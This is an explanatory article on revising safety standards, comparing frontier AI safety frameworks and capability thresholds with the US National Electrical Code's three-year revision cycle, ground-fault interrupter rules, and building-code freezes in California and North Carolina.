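# How often AI safety standards should be revised and what should trigger revision

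## What it means to revise a safety standard

A safety standard is a written set of technical or procedural requirements for keeping a risk low, such as the rules for wiring houses or testing pacemakers. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier AI, have published safety rules for themselves, and governments and standards bodies have started to write rules for them too. All such rules reflect what their drafters knew at the time. As technology changes and people learn from accidents, someone has to decide whether to revise them. Engineers have long had to decide how often to do this and what should prompt it. The question has become pressing in AI because the systems can change a good deal within a year.

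### Standards, codes and safety frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) describes international standards as documents that experts develop by consensus and that recognised bodies approve and review every few years. The best known of these bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose review periods range from three to twelve years. In the United States, private associations do much of the same work, including the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the country's electrical code.

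A code is a standard that its drafters intend for adoption as law. NFPA's *Codes & Standards Background* defines it as a broad compilation of provisions, or as a standard "suitable for adoption into law independently of other codes and standards". Many narrower standards become part of a code. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, committees on building standards generally write them for inclusion in a model code, because states and cities would rather use one code that organizes the essential standards than cite each standard separately.

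A safety framework is a document that an AI developer writes alone and publishes, saying how it assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. In Anthropic's framework, for example, one level is the ability to give significant help to people with only a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needs stronger protection against theft and against misuse by its users.

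Ziosi and colleagues credit international standards with a mature vocabulary and decades of use in dangerous industries, but find them abstract and too slow for frontier AI. Frameworks are concrete and quick to change, but they often leave unstated what counts as a risk or why a threshold is set where it is.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Publishing a standard does not by itself make it binding. A legislature or city council can adopt a code as law, often with local amendments. A customer or an insurer can write a standard into a contract, so that a firm that ignores it breaks the contract. A regulator can also cite a standard in a rule, as the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, does. EC&M's *Codes vs. Standards* explains that the standards OSHA cites have the same legal force as the rest of its rules.

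Such citations are usually dated references, which point to one named edition. US federal law requires an agency that incorporates a publication by reference to state its title, date and edition, according to the eCFR, the government's online compilation of regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the legal effect to the approved edition and states that "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." An agency that wants to use the newer text must publish notice of the change and seek approval for it, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

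Adopting a specific edition into law prevents a private committee from changing the law by voting on a new edition. It also means that the binding rule can stay the same after the committee revises the standard. State of Maine's *State Adopted NFPA Standards*, for example, lists the 2018 edition of the fire prevention code alongside the 2005 edition of the standard for foam extinguishing systems and the 2008 edition for carbon dioxide systems. An old edition can still be sound, so the dates alone do not show that anyone in Maine is less safe.

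### The stages of a revision

A revision begins with a trigger, such as a scheduled date, an accident, a petition or a new technical ability. A committee collects proposals, debates them and drafts a text. In the American system that NIST describes, the committee must then release the draft for public comment and answer every comment with either a technical explanation or a modification. If time runs out on a question, the committee can hold it over for the next edition.

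Approval requires a formal vote. In the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, which now also covers AI, publication required approval from at least 75% of the national bodies voting, according to ISO (1994). ISO divides the process into numbered stages (preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval, publication) and withdraws the old text when a new one replaces it. The catalogue entry for ISO's *General terms and their definitions concerning standardization and related activities* (1991) records one such withdrawal.

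Approval is followed by adoption, through one of the routes above, and then by compliance, when firms change what they do and inspectors start to check. An AI developer can skip most of these steps. It drafts its own framework, approves it internally, and can apply it the same day.

A standards body can review a standard without revising it, because a review only checks whether the text is still adequate, while a revision changes it. For example, ISO reviewed the later edition of the same vocabulary guide, *Standardization and related activities* (2004), in 2024 and confirmed it, leaving a twenty-year-old text in force. A duty to review a standard every five years therefore doesn't guarantee a new text every five years, and a law or company can fulfill a commitment to "regular review" without changing the text at all.

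### Activating a safeguard and reopening the text

The word "trigger" covers two events in discussions of AI safety, and running them together makes a text look more adaptable than it is.

Suppose a building code requires sprinklers above a certain height. If an owner adds three floors and the building passes that height, the sprinkler rule applies without any revision to the code, because the drafters foresaw tall buildings and wrote a rule for them. Now suppose builders start covering towers in a new material that burns in a way the drafters never considered. The code doesn't address this hazard, and will do so only if someone revises it.

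A capability threshold in a safety framework is a defined level of ability in an AI model at which stronger safeguards or a new assessment are required. It marks the point "when we need to upgrade our protections", as Anthropic puts it in a passage quoted by METR. Upgrading them does not change the framework itself. METR therefore lists capability thresholds and provisions for updating the policy as separate components. Nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds, while all twelve had some provision for updates.

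Thresholds cover only the risks that each company chose to include, and those choices differ. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, Anthropic's covered weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's list also included persuasion. On that listing, a Meta model that became able to automate AI research would not have crossed any threshold, and Meta would have had to revise its framework to add one. A threshold can also be in the right place but trigger safeguards that have turned out to be too weak since the drafters chose them.

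Drafters can link the two mechanisms, for example by requiring a review of the text whenever a threshold is crossed. They have to write this requirement in, because a framework may have many thresholds but no rule about when to change them.

### How long a lesson takes to become binding

A simple model helps to show where the time goes. Suppose a committee opens a standard every T months and at no other time. A lesson, such as an accident report or a new test result, arrives t months after the last opening and so waits T − t months for the next. If lessons are equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle, the wait ranges from almost nothing to T and averages T/2. Drafting and approval then take D months. Last comes the adoption lag, A, the time between publication of the new edition and the date on which it binds anyone. The average delay from lesson to binding rule is

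T/2 + D + A.

A hypothetical standard opens for revision every 36 months, and each revision takes 24 months to draft and another 12 to be adopted. A new lesson waits 18 months on average for the next revision to open, so the average delay is 18 + 24 + 12 = 54 months. The delay is 36 months for a lesson that arrives just before a revision opens and 72 months for one that arrives just after. The cycle length is realistic, since a list of code schedules from the American Concrete Institute shows NFPA codes on a three-year cycle.

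The cycle accounts for only a third of the delay in this example. Even if the committee could open the text at any time, making T zero, the delay would still be 36 months. Cutting a month from drafting or adoption shortens the average delay by a month, twice as much as cutting a month from the cycle. If the committee runs out of time and postpones the question to the next revision, that adds a full cycle and brings the average delay to 90 months.

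The model is crude, and its three simplifications all make frequent revision look more effective than it would be. It assumes that people recognise a lesson immediately, which they often do not. It stops when the rule becomes binding, before anyone has complied. It also treats the three terms as independent, which they probably are not. If editions come faster than states can adopt them, some states will skip editions, and A will grow as T shrinks.

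The 54 months can be compared with the speed of AI progress, for which a common measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an AI system should succeed with a given probability. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the doubling time for some cybersecurity tasks at roughly eight months. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI derived a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software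 tasks.

| Delay in the invented standard | Growth in task length if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag alone (12 months) | about 3 times | about 6 times |
| Drafting and adoption, no wait for an opening (36 months) | about 23 times | about 200 times |
| Full average delay (54 months) | about 110 times | about 2,900 times |

The bottom row is not a forecast. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and the longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, so the newest models are already near the top of what the test can measure. The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times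 could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear what a doubling means, because equal multiples of task length are not equal gains in ability, let alone in danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, for AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

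Even so, the slower estimate allows nearly seven doublings before the average lesson becomes binding, and more recent evidence does not point to a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Progress can come in jumps, too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended network, which the institute ran with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

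### Too slow, or too easy to change

When revision is long delayed, outdated practice stays binding, which is the more familiar failure. Inspectors still enforce the edition that the law cites, and firms still spend money to meet it, after the leading experts have adopted newer practices.

Frequent revision costs money because each new edition requires firms to redesign products and repeat tests, and inspectors to retrain. It can also weaken the rules without attracting much notice. Each revision gives those who find a requirement burdensome another chance to soften it, and few outsiders will compare the tenth version with the ninth line by line. AI developers' own safety frameworks are the most exposed to this, since the same company writes, approves and must follow the text. Delay is hardly a problem for these frameworks, and whether developers' edits strengthen or weaken them matters at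 least as much as how quickly the edits are made.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future frontier AI standards set clear criteria for updates and provide for regular review, which leaves open what the criteria should be and how often reviews should happen. Supporters of fixed-cycle revision would reopen a standard at set intervals regardless of events, so that everyone can plan and nobody has to argue for a review before getting one. Many of those who pay for the changes would rather revise as rarely as possible, if necessary under a moratorium, a legal bar on changing a standard for a set period. Incident-triggered revision starts when an accident, near miss or discovered defect shows that the standard is inadequate, and it often relies on an interim amendment, a change issued between editions by a faster procedure. Capability-triggered revision starts when the technology can do something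 the drafters did not foresee, ideally before anyone has been hurt. Lawmakers can also keep legal duties stable while letting the technical detail beneath them change, as they do for medical devices. These approaches can be combined. For example, a standard that reopens after incidents can also have a backstop, a latest date for review that applies if nothing else has triggered one.

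## Revising on a fixed schedule: the US electrical code

The National Electrical Code sets the rules for wiring American buildings. It dates from 1897 and had reached its 55th edition by 2019, according to *2020 NEC Continues the Tradition of Electrical Safety* (2019), an article from NEMA, the trade association of electrical manufacturers. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a new edition every three years, and many states and cities adopt it with few changes.

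Revising a standard on a fixed schedule avoids arguments over whether to reopen it. If a rule can change only after an accident, anyone who profits from the rule can delay the change by disputing that the accident was serious or that the rule had anything to do with it. Such a dispute doesn't delay the electrical code's revision cycle, because the NFPA will invite proposals anyway, leaving only what to change to be decided.

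Scheduled revision also allows a code to respond to slow changes that no single event marks. In the early 1970s one proposer asked for more protection against electric shock because Americans were using far more appliances in their kitchens, bathrooms and garages. The National Bureau of Standards (1976), a federal research agency, reprinted the comment in its *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage*. It would be hard to say when household appliances had become numerous enough to justify a new rule, but a new edition of the code was due anyway.

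Fixed dates also let people plan. Manufacturers can time their product tests, and states can prepare to adopt an edition before it is published. Finally, fixed dates limit the wait after a proposal is rejected. The proposer knows when the next attempt comes, and opponents can't postpone it.

### One cycle, with dates

RVIA's *2029 NEC Revision Cycle*, a schedule from the trade association for recreational vehicles, gives the planned dates for two successive editions.

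| Step | 2026 edition | 2029 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Public input opens | 1 January 2023 | 30 September 2025 |
| Public input closes | 7 September 2023 | 9 April 2026 |
| Panels meet on the first draft | 15–26 January 2024 | 22 September–3 October 2026 |
| NFPA posts the first draft | 10 July 2024 | 10 June 2027 |
| Public comment closes | 28 August 2024 | 29 July 2027 |
| Panels meet on the second draft | 14–26 October 2024 | 4–16 October 2027 |
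| NFPA posts the second draft | 21 March 2025 | 24 March 2028 |
| Last day to give notice of a floor motion | 18 April 2025 | 21 April 2028 |
| Members vote on floor motions | 19–20 June 2025 | 22–23 June 2028 |
| Standards Council meets | 19–21 August 2025 | about 27–29 August 2028 |
| Standards Council issues the edition | about 11 September 2025 | about 18 September 2028 |

Anyone can submit a public input, which is a proposed change with reasons. Eighteen code-making panels, each responsible for part of the code, then vote on the proposals. Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association with a seat on every panel, says the other interests represented are manufacturers, inspectors, users, installers, labor, consumers, testing laboratories and special experts. A panel that rejects a proposal must give its reason in writing. During the comment stage, the public can respond to the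 panels' decisions, but nobody can introduce a new idea.

A simple majority can pass a motion at an NFPA committee meeting, but the change then needs approval from two-thirds of the members on a letter ballot, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*. Just over a third of a panel can therefore block a change. A Correlating Committee checks that the panels' work fits together. Its own revisions need approval from a majority of eligible voters and on three-quarters of returned ballots, according to *NEC Second Draft Correlating Committee and Ballot to Forward FINAL Ballot Results* (Caldwell, 2025).

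The last two steps are open to people who lost in the panels. They can give notice of a motion and, if the NFPA certifies it, argue for it at the annual meeting. They can then appeal to the Standards Council, which oversees all of the NFPA's codes. Several motions on the rules for electric vehicle charging failed at the annual meeting in June 2025. McGee (2025), in *Standards Council Meeting August 18th*, appealed on behalf of the engineers who write the car industry's charging standards. The Council ruled against the contested provision, and the 2026 edition omits it.

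By the dates in the table, someone who noticed a hazard on 8 September 2023 had just missed the deadline for the 2026 edition and would wait five years, until September 2028, for a new rule to be published. Someone who noticed it just before 9 April 2026 would wait 29 months. If hazards come to light evenly over the period between those deadlines, the average wait is about 45 months. In an emergency, the NFPA can shorten the wait by issuing a Tentative Interim Amendment.

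### The ground-fault circuit interrupter

The ground-fault circuit interrupter shows what this process produces over half a century. It compares the current flowing out along one wire with the current flowing back along the other, which are equal in a healthy circuit. If a person standing on wet ground touches a live part, some of the current returns through the person's body instead, and the device detects the difference and cuts the power.

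American ground-fault interrupters trip at 5 milliamperes. The National Bureau of Standards put the highest current at which people can still let go of a live object at about 6 milliamperes for women and 9 for men. An ordinary household fuse or circuit breaker cuts the power only when the current passes 15 or 20 amperes, thousands of times more. If 240 milliamperes flow through the body, about the worst case on a household circuit, the interrupter cuts the power within roughly 25 milliseconds. The victim feels the shock but should survive. The device does not protect someone who touches both wires at once, because the outgoing and returning currents still match.

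The 5-milliampere version appeared in 1962. The 1968 edition of the code was the first to mention interrupters, and it recommended but did not require them for receptacles (sockets) near swimming pools. The 1971 edition made them compulsory there. It also required them for outdoor receptacles at homes from January 1973 and on construction sites from January 1974, which gave builders and manufacturers notice. The 1975 edition added bathrooms.

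Some early measures were dropped or postponed. The 1971 edition suggested interrupters for the sockets that supply boats in marinas, but the 1975 edition dropped the suggestion, apparently because boats leak too much current for the device to work. In July 1974 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, postponed enforcement of the construction-site rule while it reconsidered.

The requirement was extended to more of the house over the next four decades. According to a list from Independent Electrical Contractors, it covered garages from 1978, kitchen counters within six feet of a sink from 1987, crawl spaces from 1990, all kitchen counters from 1996, receptacles near any sink from 2011 and laundry areas from 2014. The 2020 edition removed limits on current and extended the rule from 125-volt receptacles to those of up to 250 volts, which added clothes dryers and stoves. Several children had died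 from shocks involving those appliances.

While the panels were preparing the 1975 edition, proposers asked for protection in kitchens, arguing that people use ungrounded hand-held appliances next to water there. The code didn't require it until 1987, four editions later. The fixed schedule let supporters try again several times, but a proposal still failed if more than a third of a panel voted against it.

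However, the opponents had reason to worry about false trips. One commenter warned that heating elements in some dishwashers and refrigerators leaked up to 100 milliamperes, which would have tripped an interrupter constantly. In South Africa, manufacturers had to take 5-milliampere units off the market because they tripped so often. A household whose refrigerator keeps losing power to false trips may well remove the interrupter. Some of the twelve-year wait was therefore for appliances to improve, and an earlier mandate might have discredited the interrupter.

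The same problem shaped the 2026 edition. High-efficiency heating and cooling equipment produces currents at unusual frequencies, which can trip an interrupter when nothing is wrong. According to the Minnesota Board of Electricity's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the edition includes a note pointing installers to interrupters that tolerate high frequencies and an exception allowing a special-purpose device for outdoor heating and cooling equipment.

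### What the electrocution figures can show

Supporters of prompt adoption credit the interrupter with a sharp fall in deaths. *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, from the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), reports that annual electrocutions have fallen by 80% since the 1975 edition, from 1,224 in 1975 to 249 in 2020. Those involving consumer products fell by 93%, from 562 to 40.

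The counting method changed partway through the second series. Until 2002 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that keeps the count, could examine fewer than half of the relevant death certificates and had to estimate the rest. It also assumed that any product-related electrocution at a home, farm or recreation site was within its jurisdiction. Hnatov (2009), in *2004 Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, reviewed nearly all the certificates individually and cut the estimate for 2002 from 180 deaths to 60. The 93% includes the 120 deaths removed from that year's figure by better counting.

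The figure of 40 for 2020 is also doubtful. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) puts that year's deaths at about 90 and reports an upward trend in the death rate since 2011. A large part of the rise came from fractal wood burning, a craft in which people run high-voltage current across wet wood, often using parts from a microwave oven. It killed at least 25 people in 2019. Wiring rules do little to prevent these deaths because people build the high-voltage equipment themselves.

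A fairer test stops before the break and compares consumer-product deaths with all other electrocutions, such as those of line workers, which household interrupters could hardly have prevented. Between 1971–75 and 1997–2001, consumer-product deaths fell by 67% on average, while all other electrocutions fell by 52%. Much of the improvement would probably have happened without interrupters in homes, although interrupters on construction sites may have contributed to the 52% fall. The larger fall in consumer-product deaths is consistent with a benefit from the household rules, but better insulation and safer appliances could explain some of the difference.

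Direct tests of the device are more convincing than the death counts. In experiments that the National Bureau of Standards describes, a researcher gave anaesthetised dogs 1,600 shocks from one limb to another through commercial interrupters. None caused ventricular fibrillation, the fatal disturbance of the heart. Another 800 shocks straight across the chest caused 36 cases, though people rarely receive a shock that way. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, later estimated that interrupters prevent 81% to 95% of the deaths they could address.

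It is harder to say whether each extension of the rule was worth its cost. In *Economic Considerations*, written for the CPSC, Karels (2003) examined a proposal to protect about ten more circuits in every new home. He started with an average of 196 deaths a year, excluded the 53% that interrupters could not prevent or that existing rules already covered, and concluded that the proposal could prevent 75 to 88 deaths a year. Assuming a 40-year life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit was $86 to $100 per household, against a cost of $50. With a 30-year life and a 7% rate, the benefit and cost were about equal.

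Karels worked from the old death count, though. If the later correction applies equally to the 1990s, the benefit drops to about a third, or roughly $29 to $33, and no longer covers the cost. An interrupter might have prevented some of the deaths that the recount excluded, so the true benefit is probably higher. Still, the calculation suggests that regular revision can extend a good idea to uses where the benefit no longer covers the cost, since the best uses come first and each later edition protects against rarer accidents.

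### Which edition the states enforce

New editions matter only where someone adopts them. The *NEC Adoption List* from Mike Holt Enterprises, a firm that trains electricians, gives each state's edition and its effective date. In early December 2026, about fifteen months after the latest edition was due out, adoption stood as follows.

| Edition in force statewide | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 |
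| 2023 | 18 |
| 2020 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 (Tennessee) |
| 2008 | 1 (Indiana, for commercial buildings) |
| Moving to the 2026 edition on 31 December 2026 | 1 (Washington) |
| No statewide edition | 6 |

State counts vary slightly depending on how adoption is defined. In September, Morris (2026) reported 19 states for the 2023 edition and six for the 2026 edition in *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*.

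A prepared state can adopt a new edition in less than a year. Minnesota's review committee met on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the planned issue date, and went through the changes one by one, with a column for marking those that needed a cost analysis. The new edition took effect there on 17 August 2026, an adoption lag of about eleven months. Adding the average of 45 months for publication gives about 56 months from hazard to binding rule, close to the 54 months in the invented example earlier.

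Pennsylvania brought the 2020 edition into force on 1 January 2026, when the 2026 edition was already in print. Wisconsin went straight from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition in September 2026. Indiana's commercial buildings still follow the 2008 edition, with state amendments, although six newer ones have been published. Its rules for one- and two-family homes are based on the 2017 edition. A faster national cycle would not help those buildings, because the delay comes from the state.

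Even in the states that adopt new editions fastest, old editions still apply to old buildings. The code's requirements are not retroactive, so homes built before 1973 have no interrupters unless an owner has added them (CPSC, *Electrical Safety Month Inexpensive Device Protects Consumers Against Shock Electrocution*). The National Bureau of Standards noted in 1976 that authorities were ignoring older houses, where the danger might well be greater.

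### Objections to the cycle

Critics complain that one cycle starts as soon as the last one ends. The NFPA planned to open public input for the 2029 edition 19 days after issuing the 2026 edition. The deadline for new proposals for the 2029 edition passed on 9 April 2026, before any state had begun enforcing the 2026 edition. Massachusetts was the first to do so, on 24 April.

This worry dates back at least to the drafting of the 1975 edition, when a commenter asked the panels not to add interrupter requirements until there was "solid favorable evidence" from the outdoor receptacles that already had to have them. The panels extended the requirements to bathrooms anyway. Defenders of the schedule can reply that proposers draw on experience with earlier editions, and that laboratory tests and manufacturers' records don't depend on state enforcement. Still, lessons about problems that show up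 only in use, such as false alarms or installers' mistakes, usually arrive too late for the next edition and have to wait for the one after. Opening public input a year later would fix much of this without lengthening the cycle, if the panels could draft faster.

Commercial influence is a more serious charge, and one case is well documented. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, asked the NFPA to approve its product. A panel agreed. Steel conduit makers then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel group spent over $100,000 on the voters' expenses and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

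The NFPA's board found that the steel makers had circumvented the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded the plastic conduit company $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court held that the immunity for political lobbying did not cover the steel makers' conduct. There was also a real safety concern that burning plastic conduit might release toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury accepted that the leading steel company believed at least in part that the product was unsafe.

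The case offers evidence both for and against a fixed schedule. The NFPA refused the plastic conduit company an interim amendment because it saw no emergency. But the code came up for revision again on schedule, and the 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three stories. The 1987 edition allowed it in all buildings. If the code had been revised only after accidents, the company might have waited much longer, because no accident would prove that the code should allow a product it had left out.

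Companies can also use the process to create demand. Manufacturers sell more interrupters whenever the code requires them in another room, and they sit on the panels that decide. The two-thirds ballot and the mix of interests limit what manufacturers can do alone, but don't supply independent evidence. In *High drama at the NFPA. 14 AWG Copper Clad Aluminum Conductors*, an online discussion among electricians about a new type of wire, one participant complained that each side's safety argument "lined up exactly with their pocketbooks" and that the NFPA had no way to commission a neutral test. That is one person's impression, but neutral testing would answer the objection better than a longer cycle, which would leave the same companies voting less often with more at stake each time.

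The third complaint is that minor edits crowd out major ones. The code does get many minor edits. One of the Correlating Committee's revisions for the 2026 edition replaced the phrase "overcurrent protective device" with its abbreviation throughout the text, and all eleven members who returned ballots approved it. Minnesota's labor department alone submitted about 40 proposals. Meanwhile, the code kept a basic structure that dates from 1937, with new technologies added wherever they fitted best, according to 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment technicians. The NFPA now plans to reorganize the code's nine chapters into more than twenty in the 2029 edition.

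The small edits may not have delayed the large one. Many of them correct wording that inspectors and installers read differently, and outsiders often find these faults. In another discussion, *2029 Public Inputs*, a retired electrician who has never sat on a panel reported that 30 to 40 of his proposals had entered the code since the 1984 cycle. Substantial requirements are also adopted. The 2026 edition requires independent certification of some medium-voltage equipment and of higher-voltage equipment, but delays the requirement until 2029 and 2032 respectively because the laboratories to test the equipment don't yet exist.

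Reorganising the code is hardest mainly on the people who have to relearn it. Miller, in *The National Electrical Code is Evolving*, found electricians at a conference apprehensive about the 2029 layout, and one joked that it might be time to retire. Technical changes will continue during the reorganisation, so in 2029 electricians will have to work out which rules have changed and which have only moved.

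### Reviewing without revising

The NFPA revises each of its standards every three to five years, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*. For the electrical code, the normal result is a new edition. ISO's systematic review also follows a fixed schedule, but it doesn't normally lead to a new edition. Every five years, the national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm the standard as it stands, revise it or withdraw it.

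Confirming the existing text by default, unless someone makes the case for revising it, would suit much of the electrical code. A confirmed text gives states nothing new to adopt, so the gap between the latest edition and the one in force stops growing, and a small improvement in wording seldom triggers a revision of the whole document. However, people who want a revision must first persuade others that the text is inadequate, which restores part of the burden that a fixed schedule is supposed to remove. Members with little time or interest can also confirm a standard without reading it closely. One remedy is to require written reasons for confirming a text, as the NFPA already does when a panel rejects a proposal. An AI developer that promises an annual review of its safety framework must also choose whether to confirm or revise by default.

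## Revising less often: building codes and the case for stability

Many American home builders want building codes to change much less often. California largely gave them that in June 2025 with AB 130, a law that bars most new state and local building rules for housing for nearly six years.

California publishes a new edition of its building code every three years. Until 2025 it also adopted substantial amendments halfway between editions. Most of the text comes from national model codes, chiefly those of the International Code Council, a nonprofit run by builders, regulators, engineers and architects. About 20 state agencies then add their own requirements, and cities and counties can add more.

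### The builders' case

*AB 306 (Schultz)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, sets out the argument for a pause. A project has to meet the code in force when the developer applies for a building permit, so a new edition that takes effect before then can force a redesign. Developers of affordable housing are especially exposed because they need money from several funders and may go through more than one edition of the code while they raise it. Laura Archuleta, who runs a nonprofit developer in Irvine, told the news outlet CalMatters that redesigning can delay a project "another year or two".

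Architects, contractors, tradespeople and inspectors also have to retrain for each edition. The committee's staff complained, as critics of the electrical code do, that the cycles overlap. In March 2025 state agencies were already planning workshops on amendments to an edition that would not take effect until January 2026. Many projects take longer than 18 months, so agencies were estimating the cost of the next change before developers had finished buildings under the last one.

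No one adds up the costs either. Each agency analyses its own proposals, and additions that are reasonable individually can cost too much together. Nick Schultz, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, cited industry estimates that 15 years of code changes had added $50,000 to $100,000 to the cost of a single-family home.

The builders' supporters also argue that tightening an already strict code for new homes would do little to cut the state's emissions. California has about 14.6 million existing homes and has rarely completed more than 100,000 new ones a year since 2018. The committee's staff, drawing on a Stanford University report, calculated that a 5% energy saving in existing homes would match ten years of building new homes that used no net energy.

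Other reformers would slow the cycle without stopping it. The Housing Affordability Institute's *Writing Better Building Codes* proposes longer adoption timelines, so that researchers can study whether a change is needed and whether it works. Erickson's *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny* (2026) calls for field trials before new mandates spread. Connecticut has moved to a longer cycle, mainly to keep housing affordable, according to Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026).

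### What AB 130 stops

The freeze began as a separate bill, AB 306, after wildfires in January 2025 destroyed more than 13,000 homes and apartments around Los Angeles. It passed the Assembly with no votes against, then stalled in the Senate. After five sets of amendments, lawmakers moved a narrower version into a 212-page budget bill, according to *AB 306 Provisions Signed by Governor Newsom via State Budget Process*, an account by the state's association of building officials (CALBO).

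The table follows the statutory text in the California Building Standards Commission's *AB 130* (2026).

| Kind of change | Period of the bar | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| State rules for housing | 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031 | Emergency standards for health and safety; the State Fire Marshal's wildfire rules; the latest model codes and corrections to them; federal accessibility requirements; rules that take effect on or after 1 January 2032 |
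| City and county rules for housing | 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031 | Emergency standards; "home hardening" against wildfire; rules equivalent to those in effect on 30 September 2025; some measures under existing climate plans; administrative changes |
| State changes between three-yearly editions, for all buildings | Permanent | Clarifications that leave the substance alone; emergency standards; the State Fire Marshal's wildfire rules; corrections to model codes; federal accessibility requirements |

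Under the exception for model codes, California can still adopt each new edition of those codes, including the National Electrical Code, on the usual three-year schedule. The freeze mainly affects what California and its cities add themselves, above all the energy rules for homes, so it is much narrower than many accounts suggest. For example, *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms*, from the National Association of Home Builders, describes a bar on any change to residential codes except in emergencies or to reduce wildfire damage.

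The state will skip the 2028 update of those energy rules (Takemura 2025, *California halts building code updates in a blow to electrification*). The Energy Commission is concentrating on non-residential buildings instead, according to slides by one of its officials (Vicent 2026, *CALBO ABM*). The next residential update can take effect in 2032, six years after the last. Nine environmental and planning groups pointed out in SPUR's *AB 306 (Schultz and Rivas) Building Regulations* (2025) that an earlier draft of the law might have delayed that update to 2034, because agencies could not have considered new rules until 2031. Under the final law, agencies can prepare rules for 2032 during the moratorium.

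The California Building Standards Commission's *Information Bulletin 25-05* (2025) shows that the limits on changes between editions will outlast the moratorium. Substantive changes that could once have gone into the mid-cycle supplement must now wait for a full edition. Opportunities to make them will come every 36 months instead of every 18, so the average wait rises from nine months to 18. Builders wanted this because, in NAHB's view, advocates had used the supplements for years to get "onerous changes through".

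AB 130 also protects approved designs. Once a builder has a permit for a model home, later homes of the same design in the same jurisdiction can follow the same rules for ten years, unless the design changes substantially. A developer can therefore finish a large estate under one code. But the clause itself has no end date and no exception for emergency standards. Read literally, it would let a builder start a home in 2034 from a design approved in 2026 and ignore an emergency rule adopted in between. In *Information Bulletin 25-03* (2025), the California Building Standards Commission declined to interpret the clause and advised local officials to consult their lawyers.

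### North Carolina's older code

Before California paused its strict code, North Carolina had paused an old one. In 2023 North Carolina's energy rules for new homes dated from 2009 to 2012, apart from minor revisions, according to WFAE's *NC House passes bill to delay energy efficiency rule updates* (2023). The state's Building Code Council wanted to update them to the 2021 international standard. The legislature blocked the update with House Bill 488, overriding the governor's veto in August 2023. WUNC's *How the home building industry got a bill to delay new energy* (2023) draws on emails showing that lobbyists for the state's home builders spent months writing and rewriting the bill with legislative staff.

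Besides blocking stricter energy rules, the bill prohibited routine inspections of exterior sheathing, the panels that line a house's walls and roof, wherever the design wind speed is below 140 miles per hour. The council had been considering these inspections to check that homes could withstand hurricanes. NRDC's *General Assembly Overrides Governor Cooper’s Veto on House Bill 488*, a statement from an environmental group, cites a federal finding that North Carolina already had the weakest building codes in the Southeast.

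News reports, including *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates* (Boraks, 2023), gave 2031 as the end of the freeze. The legislature's staff summary, *House Bill 488* (Marsilio, 2023), gives 1 January 2026. The council is supposed to review its codes every six years, so an update that missed one review could wait until about 2031 for the next, which may explain the later date.

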